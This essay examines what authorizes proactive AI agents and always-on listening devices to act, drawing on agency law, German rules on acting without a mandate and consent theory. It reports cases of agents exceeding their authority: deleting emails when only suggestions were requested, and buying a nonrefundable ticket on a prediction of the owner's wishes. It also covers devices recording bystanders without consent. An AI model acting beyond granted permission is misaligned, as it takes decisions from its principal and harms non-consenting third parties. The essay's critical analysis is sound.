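# What counts as authorization for AI systems that act without being asked

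## What does it mean for an AI system to act without being asked?

An uninvoked system is an AI system that observes or acts when nobody has addressed it or requested that step. Several reached the consumer market in 2026. They read their owners' mail, listen to conversation through a watch or run day and night on a computer in a data centre, and they choose when to take a note, send a warning or start a piece of work. With ordinary software, a command starts the program and shows that somebody wanted the result. An uninvoked system starts without a command, so something else must make its behaviour legitimate, perhaps a setting, an earlier agreement, a law or a guess at what the person would want. That source of legitimacy is the system's authorization, which is separate from its technical ability to act.

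In September 2026, OpenAI added always-on agents called dots to ChatGPT. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reported that an early tester's agent detected that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

The agent followed a loop that all these systems share. It observed by reading material in the tester's accounts, and inferred that someone owed him money and that no bill had gone out. It then chose among staying silent, reminding him, drafting the invoice and sending it. It acted by drafting the invoice and holding it. His answer became a new observation, which started the loop again.

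When the tester set up the agent, he did not necessarily authorize all of these steps, which differ in what they do and whom they affect. Reading his mailbox exposes the messages of everyone who has written to him. Working out the state of his finances from those messages is a further use of them, which he may not have had in mind when he connected the account. Sending the invoice would demand money from a third party in his name. OpenAI's design reflects part of this difference. When an agent has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, and during that time its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. These are limits on acting, and a read-only connection still lets an agent draw any conclusion from what it reads.

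Recording, inferring and acting each need their own authorization, because permission for one does not settle the others. This is easier to see when the material is speech. Suppose a watch summarises a lunch at which a colleague mentions a hospital appointment on Thursday. An assistant with access to the summary infers that she will be away, moves Thursday's meeting and tells the team why. The watch's owner had agreed to the summaries. The colleague might have accepted notes about the project they were discussing, and even been glad that the meeting was moved, but still have objected strongly to the assistant telling the team why. Someone else might find the rescheduling harmless and object to the listening.

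### What makes an action proactive

An assistant that speaks first has not necessarily taken the initiative. The most careful attempt to draw the line comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on assistants of this kind. They define a "proactive service intervention" relative to what the user has already specified, whether in a request or in an automation rule set up earlier. In plain words, an action qualifies if it meets four conditions:

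- The system itself introduces something that the specification did not entail. This may be an opportunity to help, a time to step in, a new subgoal, a move to gather information or a commitment to some action in the outside world.
- The system had an alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the task as given.
- It selected the action on the basis of its beliefs about what the user wants, what the situation is and what will follow.
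- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a task they share.

A timer does not act without being asked. It goes off without a fresh request, but the user set the time in advance and the timer has nothing to decide. Choosing a method within an assigned task doesn't count either. Someone who asks for a report on rental prices leaves the wording and the search path to the agent, and Tang and colleagues expressly exclude such choices. An agent does act without being asked when it chooses the task itself. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter, describes setting up a dot on her phone, entering nothing further, and beginning to receive notifications of things it had flagged. She had given the agent no task, so it initiated every notification itself.

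Many real cases lie closer to the line between requested and unrequested action, as two examples from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* show. A dot can watch websites for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. If the user asked for that search, an alert about a new listing carries out the request, even if it arrives three weeks later. A dot can also detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. The system initiates this whole errand if nobody asked it to track prices, but it is following an order if the user had written "get me refunds whenever prices drop". To tell whether an action is proactive, one therefore has to know what the user had asked for as well as what the system did.

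Asking a question can also be proactive. An agent given a vague request may weigh acting on an assumption against asking what the user meant. Tang and colleagues count the question as proactive when the answer would change what the agent does next and no protocol requires it to ask. They also distinguish initiative from autonomy, which is how far a system can go without human involvement. A system may volunteer advice without taking any further action, or it may carry out an explicit order from start to finish on its own. Their definition does not require long-term memory or constant sensing, though both give a system more information to base a guess on.

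The definition is slightly too narrow for questions of authorization. Its fourth condition makes sense for a theory of service, but it excludes an assistant that interrupts its owner solely to promote a sponsor's product, and that assistant needs authorization at least as much as a helpful one does. The broader term "proactive action" covers any action for which the system chose the occasion or goal itself and could have stayed silent, no matter who benefits.

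Not every uninvoked system takes proactive actions. A watch that summarises conversation every weekday from nine to five, on a schedule its wearer set, resembles the timer because the wearer took the initiative. But it still picks up the voices of people who had no part in setting the schedule. Similarly, Tang and colleagues have good reason not to call an agent's choice of method proactive, but an agent that completes an assigned task by logging in with a password it happened to find has done something its owner may never have permitted.

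### Access, permission and the people involved

That password shows the difference between access and permission. Access is what a system is technically able to do with the accounts, files and sensors it can reach, while permission is what someone with the standing to grant it has agreed to. In August 2026, 9to5Google reported that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could now send replies through a user's Gmail account when the user asks for one, and that the user chooses whether each message needs approval before it goes out. Two people may therefore give Claude the same access to their email, while one has authorized it to send a reply unseen and the other only to prepare a draft.

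Tang and colleagues build this separation into their account of how an agent should decide. Alongside its estimate of what the user probably wants, the agent keeps a permission ledger, a verifiable record of the things, purposes and actions the user has authorized and of when each grant expires. The ledger changes only through a verified event in which the user gives consent, changes its scope or revokes it. It does not change because the agent has become very confident that the user would not mind. Ordinary behaviour does not count as a grant either, so accepting ten suggestions in a row does not authorize the eleventh.

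The ledger records what one person has granted, but these systems affect other people too. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. In the invoice case the principal is the tester, but it can also be a company. For example, OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for a single job, such as procurement. A bystander is a person within range of the system's sensors who is not its principal, like the colleague at lunch. Non-users are all the people affected by the system who never agreed to use it. They include bystanders, the editor whose emails the tester's agent read, and the colleague's doctor, if she named him.

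Consent, in the strict sense, is agreement by the person whose interests are affected. The principal can consent for himself, but it is much less obvious that he can consent for the editor or the colleague, and only he is asked the questions on a personal assistant's settings screen.

### What is on the market in late 2026

The shift is recent, but its makers had planned it for some time. When OpenAI released an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in 2025, Isa Fulford of the team behind it said in an interview (Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*) that the user initiated every task for the time being, but that in future the agent should also do things without a request. There is a commercial reason for this. Many people don't know what to ask an assistant that can do almost anything, and the investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*,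 argues that unprompted nudges help them past this problem and keep them coming back. He also observes that the nudges depend on people connecting their email, calendars and reminders. A system that can read more can find more ways to help, so its maker has a standing reason to ask for wider access.

The products differ most in what sets them off and in what they can reach.

Apple announced Audio Intelligence, a set of listening features for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, on 9 September 2026, according to MacRumors' *Three All-New 'Audio Intelligence' Features Arrive With Apple Watch Series 12* (2026). Apple describes four features with different triggers. Sound Recognition, once on, listens for sirens, alarms and doorbells and alerts the wearer. Music Recognition identifies the song playing nearby and, if the wearer opens the relevant screen, sends a compact signature of it to the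 servers of Shazam, Apple's song-identification service. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. The watch must already have been holding that audio before the press, but Apple says the audio passes through an isolated part of the chip that neither the wearer nor Apple can open, and that no recording exists. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day and turns them into short summaries. It runs when the wearer switches it on or on a schedule by time and place, such as "only at work", and it sends a condensed version of the transcript to Apple's cloud servers for the final summary. Apple planned to release Live Rewind and Siri Recap as a beta by the end of 2026.

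Apple says all four are opt-in, but the user can opt in on another device. If Sound Recognition is already on for a user's iPhone, it turns on automatically on the watch. The user's choice about a phone, which may spend much of the day in a bag, then also applies to a microphone on the wrist.

Smart glasses add a camera. On Meta's Ray-Ban models, the wearer starts a photo or video with a button or a spoken command, and a light on the frame shows people nearby that the camera is running. In live mode, once the wearer has started a session, the assistant takes in the camera's view continuously and the wearer can talk to it without a wake phrase. A single command therefore lets the assistant observe for the whole session, including anyone who walks into view.

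The other products are personal agents, which work mainly on accounts and files. Google's CC, an experiment that Google Labs opened in December 2025, draws on the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive to email a briefing every morning. The delivery time is preset, but the system decides what deserves attention. OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on machines they control and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. A recurring timer wakes it to check whether anything needs attention. It can reach whatever the installation exposes, which may include files, the command line, a browser and logged-in accounts, so the owner largely sets the limits. Siegler (2026) recounts in *The AI Assistant Wars* that enthusiasm for OpenClaw had died down months before the large companies arrived.

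Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, and most of its uses are free. People can give it tasks, and it also has a feed that shows them suggestions. Siegler, who tested both Muse and dots, says such services monitor the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, decide what to nudge the user about, and in some cases propose actions to take on the user's behalf. Fortune reported on 22 October that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said over 10 million people had used Muse.

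Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* quotes the company's description of an agent that "comes to you with what needs your attention" as well as completing the tasks people give it. Duet can therefore act either on a request or on its own judgement.

Dots have the widest documented reach. Each has a cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work on its owner's laptop. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of the user, who chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. A dot may act because of a goal its owner set, its own search for ways to help, or something a third person writes. On OpenAI's teams, for example, dots start investigating as soon as someone reports a bug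 in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. According to OpenAI, dots became available by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. In December the company extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work. OpenAI plans to give each dot an email address and is working on having dots join meetings, where they would take notes, answer their owner's questions privately and start follow-ups. A dot could then affect everyone in the meeting while answering only to its owner.

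## What can count as permission when nobody has made a request?

A system that acts without a request can still have permission, which might come from any of five sources. The principal may have approved the particular act (express permission) or approved acts of that kind in advance (standing permission). Something else the principal said or did may reasonably cover the act (implied permission). If none of these applies, the system can rely on a judgement that the principal would agree if asked (presumed consent), or the principal can approve the act afterwards (ratification). These sources are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. In the later ones, the principal has less of a role in the decision before the system acts.

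The law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, has the most developed account of these distinctions. American lawyers usually consult the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It defines agency as beginning when one person, the principal, shows assent that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. Software is not a person and cannot legally agree to anything. Desai and Riedl (2025) therefore argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law can guide the governance of AI agents only by analogy, and they warn that treating software as a legal person could erode accountability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian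 tribunal rejected the argument. Whether an AI assistant had authority therefore depends on whether the people who supply or use it can point to something that the principal said or did.

### Permission given in advance

The simplest case is express permission, such as saying yes when a neighbour asks whether to take in a parcel. An AI system that acts without being asked usually gets express permission after proposing an action, as when an assistant drafts a refund request and asks whether to send it. The permission counts only if the person understands what they are approving and the action matches what they approved.

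Agency law sets a stricter standard for consent when the agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose an assistant's maker earns a commission from one hotel chain. Under the Restatement, the principal's consent to a booking with that chain would count only if the agent dealt fairly and disclosed every material fact that it knew, or should have known, would affect the principal's judgement. A tap on "approve" can easily fall short of this, because the user sees the hotel and the price but not the commission. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that there is no settled way to establish what an AI agent "knows", which makes it hard to determine what the agent should have disclosed. Requests for approval can also become so frequent that people stop reading them.

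A standing permission covers acts that the person will not review one by one, as when a householder tells a gardener to cut the grass whenever it needs cutting. Such permission can be very broad. DeMott, who as Reporter was responsible for drafting the Restatement, notes in *Ratification* that a principal may consent to everything an agent does on her behalf without settling the terms of any single deal.

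A standing permission can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. In law, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. A gardener hired to mow a lawn, for example, should not mow it if he finds it freshly reseeded. Software settings do not lapse this way. An assistant with permission to share its owner's calendar with her husband will keep sharing it after the couple separate, unless it infers the separation from her messages or she remembers to change the setting. Even a correct inference would not change Tang and colleagues' permission ledger, although the agent could still hold back. The legal rule usefully allows an inference about the principal's wishes to end authority but not to create it.

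### Implied permission

No instruction lists everything needed to carry it out, so agency law also authorizes some acts that the instruction leaves out. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply. That authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, given the agent's duty of loyalty.

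*Agency* (2025), a law-school text from Open Casebook, illustrates the limits with everyday examples. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. An agent whose job is to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In a similar court case, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. An AI agent that accepts a website's terms to finish a booking may exceed its authority in much the same way.

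Implied permission extends to the choice of method and the cost. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 overnight service over others at $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to choose the expensive service, given the urgency and the lack of further direction.

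All these cases start from an instruction, but an uninvoked system may have very little to go on. An owner who connects her mailbox gives the assistant some evidence of what she wants, but not enough to settle what it may do. Paying a bill it finds there is not incidental to her purpose if she wanted answers to questions about old messages, whereas almost anything is incidental if she wanted her affairs kept in order. Kolt finds the same problem in an explicit order to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The order doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to target or what kinds of deal to make. The agent has to interpret it, and in some circumstances agency law would require a human agent to go back and ask.

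The wording of a request can also rule out actions that its purpose might suggest. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Emily asks her agent which messages in her inbox could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails itself. The deleted emails were promotions, and she lost nothing important. But she had asked for suggestions and so had kept the decision for herself, even though deleting junk might be incidental to having a tidy inbox. Zhang and colleagues count the agent's actions as a failure whether or not harm follows.

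### Acting for someone without a mandate

A pipe bursts in an empty house, and a neighbour calls a plumber. The owner gave no instruction covering this, so the neighbour relies on presumed consent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that scholarship on AI agents relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other traditions, including the civil law of continental Europe. The omission matters here because civil law has a broad doctrine for the neighbour's case, negotiorum gestio (the management of another's affairs without a mandate), and modern common law does not.

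*Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) traces this doctrine to social duties among close associates in Rome, such as repairing a dilapidated house. From the eighteenth century, natural-law thinkers treated it as a fictitious contract in which the owner's consent was presumed. Economic analysts of law now describe it as a hypothetical contract that the owner and the person who stepped in would have made if the cost of reaching an agreement had not been too high.

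Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code cover taking on another person's affairs without being instructed to. Anyone who does so must act as that person's interests require, taking account of their actual or presumed wishes ("putative" intent in the translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice). The intervener must also notify them as soon as appropriate and wait for their decision unless delay entails danger. A neighbour who notices a slow drip and has the owner's number should therefore ring and wait for an answer, but if water is coming through the ceiling, the neighbour should call a plumber before contacting the owner.

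The code also lets interveners reclaim their expenses if they acted in line with the person's interest and will. If they should have realised that the person would not want the intervention, they must pay for any damage it causes, even if they did the work carefully. If they acted to ward off imminent danger, they are liable only if they acted with intent or gross negligence.

A reasonable mistake therefore protects an intervener less than it protects an agent acting under an instruction. An agent who reasonably misreads an instruction still has actual authority because the principal's words led to the error, but an intervener has no such words to rely on. Jansen reports that some writers would have reimbursed anyone who misjudged the owner's interests without negligence, but that the law never adopted the idea.

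The doctrine gives a proactive assistant much less room than it might seem to. Jansen explains that accounts based on presumed consent have always limited it to preventing harm, because nobody has to tolerate interventions that are merely useful. Most of what these products offer is merely useful, like the refund on a television whose price has dropped. An assistant on its owner's phone can also nearly always try to reach her, so her absence rarely excuses acting without asking. The neighbour has a reason to be careful because he pays the plumber himself and then asks for the money back, but an assistant spends its owner's money from the start, so she bears the loss from a bad guess unless somebody reimburses her.

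### Approval after the fact

Ratification gives an earlier act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized to do it. For example, a shop owner ratifies an assistant's unauthorized order for fifty chairs by reading the order and deciding to keep it. DeMott stresses that the owner must know all the material facts and approve something specific. In the Colorado case *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's protection fund, and the insurer that had paid the lawyer argued that taking the fund's money ratified the settlement. The court refused to assume so, because nothing the client had signed indicated that it would.

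Silence can amount to approval. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes that an act is fairly attributed to principals if they knew the material facts and either tried to take advantage of the act or waited too long to object. The Ninth Circuit's federal jury instruction *Ratification* is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision".

An activity log rarely gives an owner that much knowledge. If she scrolls past forty entries without objecting, she has not learned the material facts about any of them, so her silence does not count as approval. Later approval also cannot help the assistant decide whether to act. If it acts because she will probably approve, it is relying on presumed consent.

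It is harder to say whether past approvals count as permission. DeMott notes that under the Restatement, an agent interpreting its authority can consider that the principal knew of similar acts and did not object. Tang and colleagues take the opposite view. The legal rule suits an employee whose employer has watched a handful of decisions. But when an assistant takes hundreds of small steps a week, most of them unseen, the owner knows too little about them to support the same inference, so the stricter view seems safer.

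### Is a correct prediction as good as consent?

If a system could predict its owner's answers almost perfectly, it might seem pointless to interrupt her when it predicts she would say yes.

Philosophers commonly describe consent as a normative power, meaning that a person can make an act permissible by agreeing to it when it would otherwise wrong her, or keep it impermissible by refusing. The power is hers because the result depends on what she does. When a system acts on a prediction of what she would choose, she does nothing, and the result depends on the system's estimate. Greater accuracy makes it more likely that she gets what she would have chosen, but she still has not chosen it, so even a perfect prediction does not give the system her consent.

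Some philosophers hold that consent is a state of mind, which a person can be in without expressing it. On that view, a system that detected this state would have detected consent itself. But it could do so only if the person had already made up her mind. Someone who is asleep has no attitude to an offer she has never heard of, so the system could only predict what she would decide.

If a system correctly predicts what its owner wants, she may lose nothing when it takes a single action without asking. This is part of the reason a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want it. But the surgeon's justification also depends on urgent need and the impossibility of asking, and it ends when the patient wakes. Errors also add up over many actions. A system that is right 95 percent of the time and takes 40 steps a day will go against its owner's wishes about twice a day, and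 it won't be able to identify which steps were wrong. Its track record may also overstate its accuracy, because she had no chance to refuse the steps it took without asking.

The opposite position, that only express permission counts, would make assistance close to worthless. An employer who had to specify the courier, the service and the price for sending a document might as well send it himself. Kolt notes that requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the value of delegating, and that the duty of loyalty exists partly so that principals need not spell out every limit. An assistant limited to what its owner had already thought of would also never catch what the owner had overlooked, which is much of the reason for having one that speaks up without being asked.

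In agency law, a prediction of what the principal wants can help to interpret a grant of permission but cannot replace one. An agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, and that belief must accord with something the principal has said or done.

Permission is harder to distinguish from a prediction of what the owner would want when the permission is very broad. If an owner tells her assistant to do whatever it thinks she would want, she has consented to its acting on its predictions, and agency law would largely respect that. It would still require more specific consent where the agent has a conflicting interest. A default setting that grants the same permission is much weaker evidence of her wishes, since she may never have considered it.

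### The cancelled flight

An airline cancels a 7 a.m. flight to Denver at two in the morning, while the traveller is asleep. Her assistant finds the notice in her mailbox. The only suitable seat left is on another airline, and the $340 fare is nonrefundable.

If she told the assistant last week to get her to Denver for a hearing on the afternoon of the flight, it may buy the seat, because a replacement is incidental to getting her there and the price is comparable to the courier's $150. If the seat cost $3,400, a reasonable assistant would wake her. If only express permission counted, she would be stranded for no good reason, since she had already set the goal. But if she asked only for alerts about delays, buying a ticket would go well beyond her request. And if she gave standing permission to rebook for up to $500, but a late-evening message postponed the hearing, the assistant should conclude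 that the permission no longer covers this trip.

The case is harder if she has only connected her mailbox and stored a card. She has rebooked after every past cancellation, and the assistant estimates a 97 percent chance that she would want the seat. That prediction is not as good as her consent, because she may have decided at bedtime to attend by video, or she may prefer a refund, and nothing in her mailbox would show it.

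The German rules give better guidance. The assistant should try to reach her, by ringing if a silent notification will not wake her, and wait for her answer. If she does not pick up and the seat is about to go, it is debatable whether losing it is the kind of danger that excuses acting first. Even if it is, under section 675j of the same code a payment takes effect against the payer only if the payer consented beforehand, or consents afterwards under an advance agreement with the bank. Presumed consent might therefore support a free hold on the seat, or a place on the first airline's next flight if she could still give it up for a refund, but not a charge to her card.

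Suppose the assistant buys the ticket anyway, and she boards because by morning no other seat is left. She has probably ratified the purchase as far as the second airline is concerned. But DeMott explains that in the United States, approval given to avoid a loss does not count in the agent's favour. By analogy, she could fly on the ticket and still complain to the assistant's provider about the purchase.

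### What a principal cannot grant

If a colleague is travelling on the same reservation, even the traveller's express instruction to move the whole booking does not count as the colleague's agreement, unless he has asked the traveller to make his arrangements. Delegation passes on only the powers the principal already has. The Restatement applies a similar idea to legal capacity, so people can act through an agent only if they would have the capacity to act in person.

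Under American law on telephone marketing, a company that orders a text campaign cannot consent on behalf of the recipients, and neither can the agent that carries it out. Apart from emergencies, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids automatically dialled calls and texts to a mobile phone without the prior express consent of the person called. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a suit over one such text, in which the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the message. The claim failed because four of the companies had no agency relationship with the sender and the fifth did not know of the violation. The conditions that protect a principal from unknowingly ratifying an act can therefore leave a non-user with a claim against only the sender.

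Desai and Riedl criticise computer science for a theory of agents that considers only the user and the system, and they credit agency law with also considering third parties. But agency law best protects third parties who do business with the agent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an airline can hold a traveller to a ticket her assistant bought if something she did led the airline reasonably to believe that the assistant was authorised to buy it. The doctrine doesn't protect a colleague whose remarks at lunch end up in an assistant's notes, because she has made no deal with anyone.

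The doctrine of management without a mandate fits the colleague's situation more closely, because it focuses on the person whose affairs are at stake. When the notes concern the colleague's health, she is that person. Anyone relying on presumed consent would have to presume her consent, judge the matter by her interests and tell her promptly. If the watch records her for its owner's convenience, it serves his interests, and the doctrine gives no basis for presuming that she agrees.

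## How do always-on assistants come to record people who never agreed?

When an assistant's notes include a bystander's words, usually nobody chose to record that person. The microphone picks up every voice within range, and the device has to process the sound before it can tell whether any of it matters to its owner.

Some devices keep a rolling buffer, a short recording in which new audio continuously replaces the oldest. Live Rewind on the Apple Watch uses one, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*. The wearer decides to keep the audio after the people nearby have already spoken, so a warning at that moment comes too late for them.

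Wake-phrase detection also requires constant listening, but the device starts recording for the assistant only when incoming sound matches a phrase such as "Hey Meta". Continuous transcription, as in Siri Recap, does not need a phrase. The software turns whatever speech it can make out into text, and can then summarise the text and delete the audio within moments. The summary may last for days or years, so a product that stores no audio can still keep an account of what a stranger said.

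### False activations

A false activation happens when a device responds although nobody addressed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a device picks up 20,000 phrases a week from conversation and television, and mistakes one in 10,000 for its wake phrase. It will make two unintended recordings a week, or about a hundred a year. A million such devices would make two million a week. Even with a tiny error rate, a device can record people regularly because it picks up so much speech that is not meant for it.

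The choice of wake word affects how often an assistant activates by accident. "Anne" would be a poor choice because it sounds like "and", whereas "Anastasia" would cause fewer accidents, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024). Makers can also add a second check, but a strict one rejects real requests. Three Samsung researchers measured this trade-off in *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), using 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human reviewers had labelled unintentional. At one setting, a language model intercepted 55 percent of the unintentional activations but also rejected 21 percent of genuine requests made in noisy or otherwise difficult conditions. A more lenient setting rejected 11 percent of those requests but caught only 25 percent of the unintentional activations.

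The researchers' own system learns from what users do next, such as saying "stop" or ignoring the reply. At the lenient setting, it caught 41 percent of unintentional activations and rejected about 7 percent of genuine requests. This helps the owner more than bystanders, because the check runs after the assistant has transcribed the speech, so it can prevent an unwanted response but not the recording. The system also can't learn from bystanders who don't know the device has activated, because they don't react to it.

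In October 2026, Meta acknowledged a problem with its Ray-Ban glasses after owners complained that the glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found audio recordings and transcripts of conversations with other people in the Meta AI app, despite having turned off the setting that lets the glasses respond without "Hey Meta". The fault appeared on three pairs from two generations after a firmware update, and other owners replied that their glasses had done the same. Meta's support staff suggested disabling the microphone and camera permissions, which would have made the glasses much less useful.

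Meta later said that it had resolved the issue and that people could review and delete their voice logs in the settings. It did not explain the cause. The timing points to a fault in the update rather than ordinary mishearing, but outsiders cannot confirm this or tell how many conversations the glasses saved. The wearer had refused this kind of recording, so not even the principal had authorized it. The other people in those conversations could not review or delete the logs.

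### The Apple Watch test

The Apple Watch can record strangers without any fault or false activation. Live Rewind and Siri Recap became available to developers on 3 November 2026, in the first beta of watchOS 27.3. Both are off by default, and Apple does not offer them to people under 18.

When Siri Recap is on, the Apple Watch encrypts the speech it detects and sends it to the paired iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the text to less than half its original length. Apple's cloud servers receive the condensed text and some context, including calendar events and the user's city, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Test* (2026). Apple says the devices delete the audio immediately after processing it. The summary disappears after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves it, and it can also be exported to other apps.

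Apple's Siri Recap has some protections for people nearby. It does not label speakers, although a summary may include a name that someone said aloud. Apple designed it to leave out some sensitive details, such as financial data and government identification numbers. It also favours the conversation "most audible" to the wearer, and uses signals such as the length and clarity of speech to prioritise the wearer's own conversations over those between passers-by.

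In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, describes wearing an Apple Watch Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to listen all day. It summarised his partner's therapy session and captured parts of a phone call that his partner took in another room. In a café the following Monday, it summarised his chat with a barista, who did not know the watch was listening, including how the barista had bought a video game cheaply. While Cox then sat typing in a corner, paying no attention to the talk around him, the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers about their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived.

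When Cox asked about this, Apple repeated its published description, including the example of Siri Recap summarising a lecture in an otherwise quiet room. That example helps explain the café result. While the wearer is talking, the most audible conversation is usually his own. Once he stops, it may be the one at the next table, just as the lecturer's voice is the most audible in a lecture hall.

Cox's experience shows that ordinary users can record strangers just by using a setting that Apple provides. How often they will do so is unclear, because Cox was one person testing beta software on its broadest setting. The New Hampshire Department of Justice is reviewing the features under state law, as Cox (2026) reported in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*.

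### Why it is hard to leave bystanders out

To leave someone's voice out of a record, a device must tell it apart from the others. Siri Recap does not learn the wearer's voice, so Apple avoids building a tool that recognises people by voice but gives up the most direct way of excluding strangers. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, relays a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, who concluded that this privacy measure makes it much harder for the software to tell when the wearer is in a conversation. Her watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) also found, after two weeks of testing, that the privacy safeguards made the feature less useful.

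Recognising only the owner's voice is a possible compromise, since the owner can agree to it. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) presents CONCORD, an experimental assistant that checks voices in real time and captures only its owner's speech. It still has to analyse a stranger's voice long enough to reject it. Because it captures only one side of each conversation, it relies partly on exchanges with other people's assistants, under rules about what each may share. Those exchanges aren't possible when the other person, such as a shop worker or a grandparent, doesn't have an assistant.

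*Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (2025) describes a system that works out who is talking with its wearer and plays only those people's voices. It has to keep adjusting, because someone at a dinner table may start out talking with the wearer and then turn to a neighbour. The design depends on the wearer taking an active part in the conversation, so it would not cover Cox typing silently in the café.

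A third approach lets the model process everyone's speech but trains it to refuse questions about bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) built a training set of 3,768 sound mixtures and 75,000 questions, half about a main speaker and half about a bystander. Each question was paired with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question concerned the bystander. A model trained this way must still process the bystander's speech well enough to identify which questions to refuse, so the method limits what the model discloses about bystanders but doesn't prevent their speech from being captured.

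Even a perfect filter of this kind would have kept the barista's words, because he was talking to Cox. These systems separate participants from passers-by, but a participant may not have agreed to be recorded either.

### What people gain from it

Apple says that Siri Recap helps people remember conversations without taking notes during them. Live Rewind can help someone who missed a sentence, and Apple mentioned people who are hard of hearing in its reply to Cox. Some users have a greater need for such help. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice-operated memory assistant intended to support independent living. Its users often need to know who said something, so leaving out speakers' identities, as Apple does, would make it much less useful. The developers also recognise that some of the information it stores belongs partly to other people, so they require a visible recording state, reviewable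 records and reliable deletion. Privacy was still the first constraint that participants raised.

These benefits require different amounts of listening. A person who misses a sentence needs the last few seconds, and only when they ask. Someone with a failing memory may need a record of the whole day, but mostly of conversations with family, carers and doctors, whom they could ask for consent in advance. Neither person needs a record of strangers' conversations.

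### Do notice and opt-out designs work?

Most research on bystanders concerns camera glasses. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study, surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China about six imagined scenes, from a street to a gym. Bystanders were more worried about their privacy than wearers were about affecting it (5.07 against 4.59 out of 7). They also wanted to be asked for consent beforehand more than wearers were willing to ask, and this gap was especially wide in the gym. Depending on the scene, between 52 and 80 percent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera. Avoiding a microphone is harder, since it may mean not speaking at all. The respondents were unusually well educated and were judging cameras in hypothetical situations, so the figures may not carry over to a listening watch.

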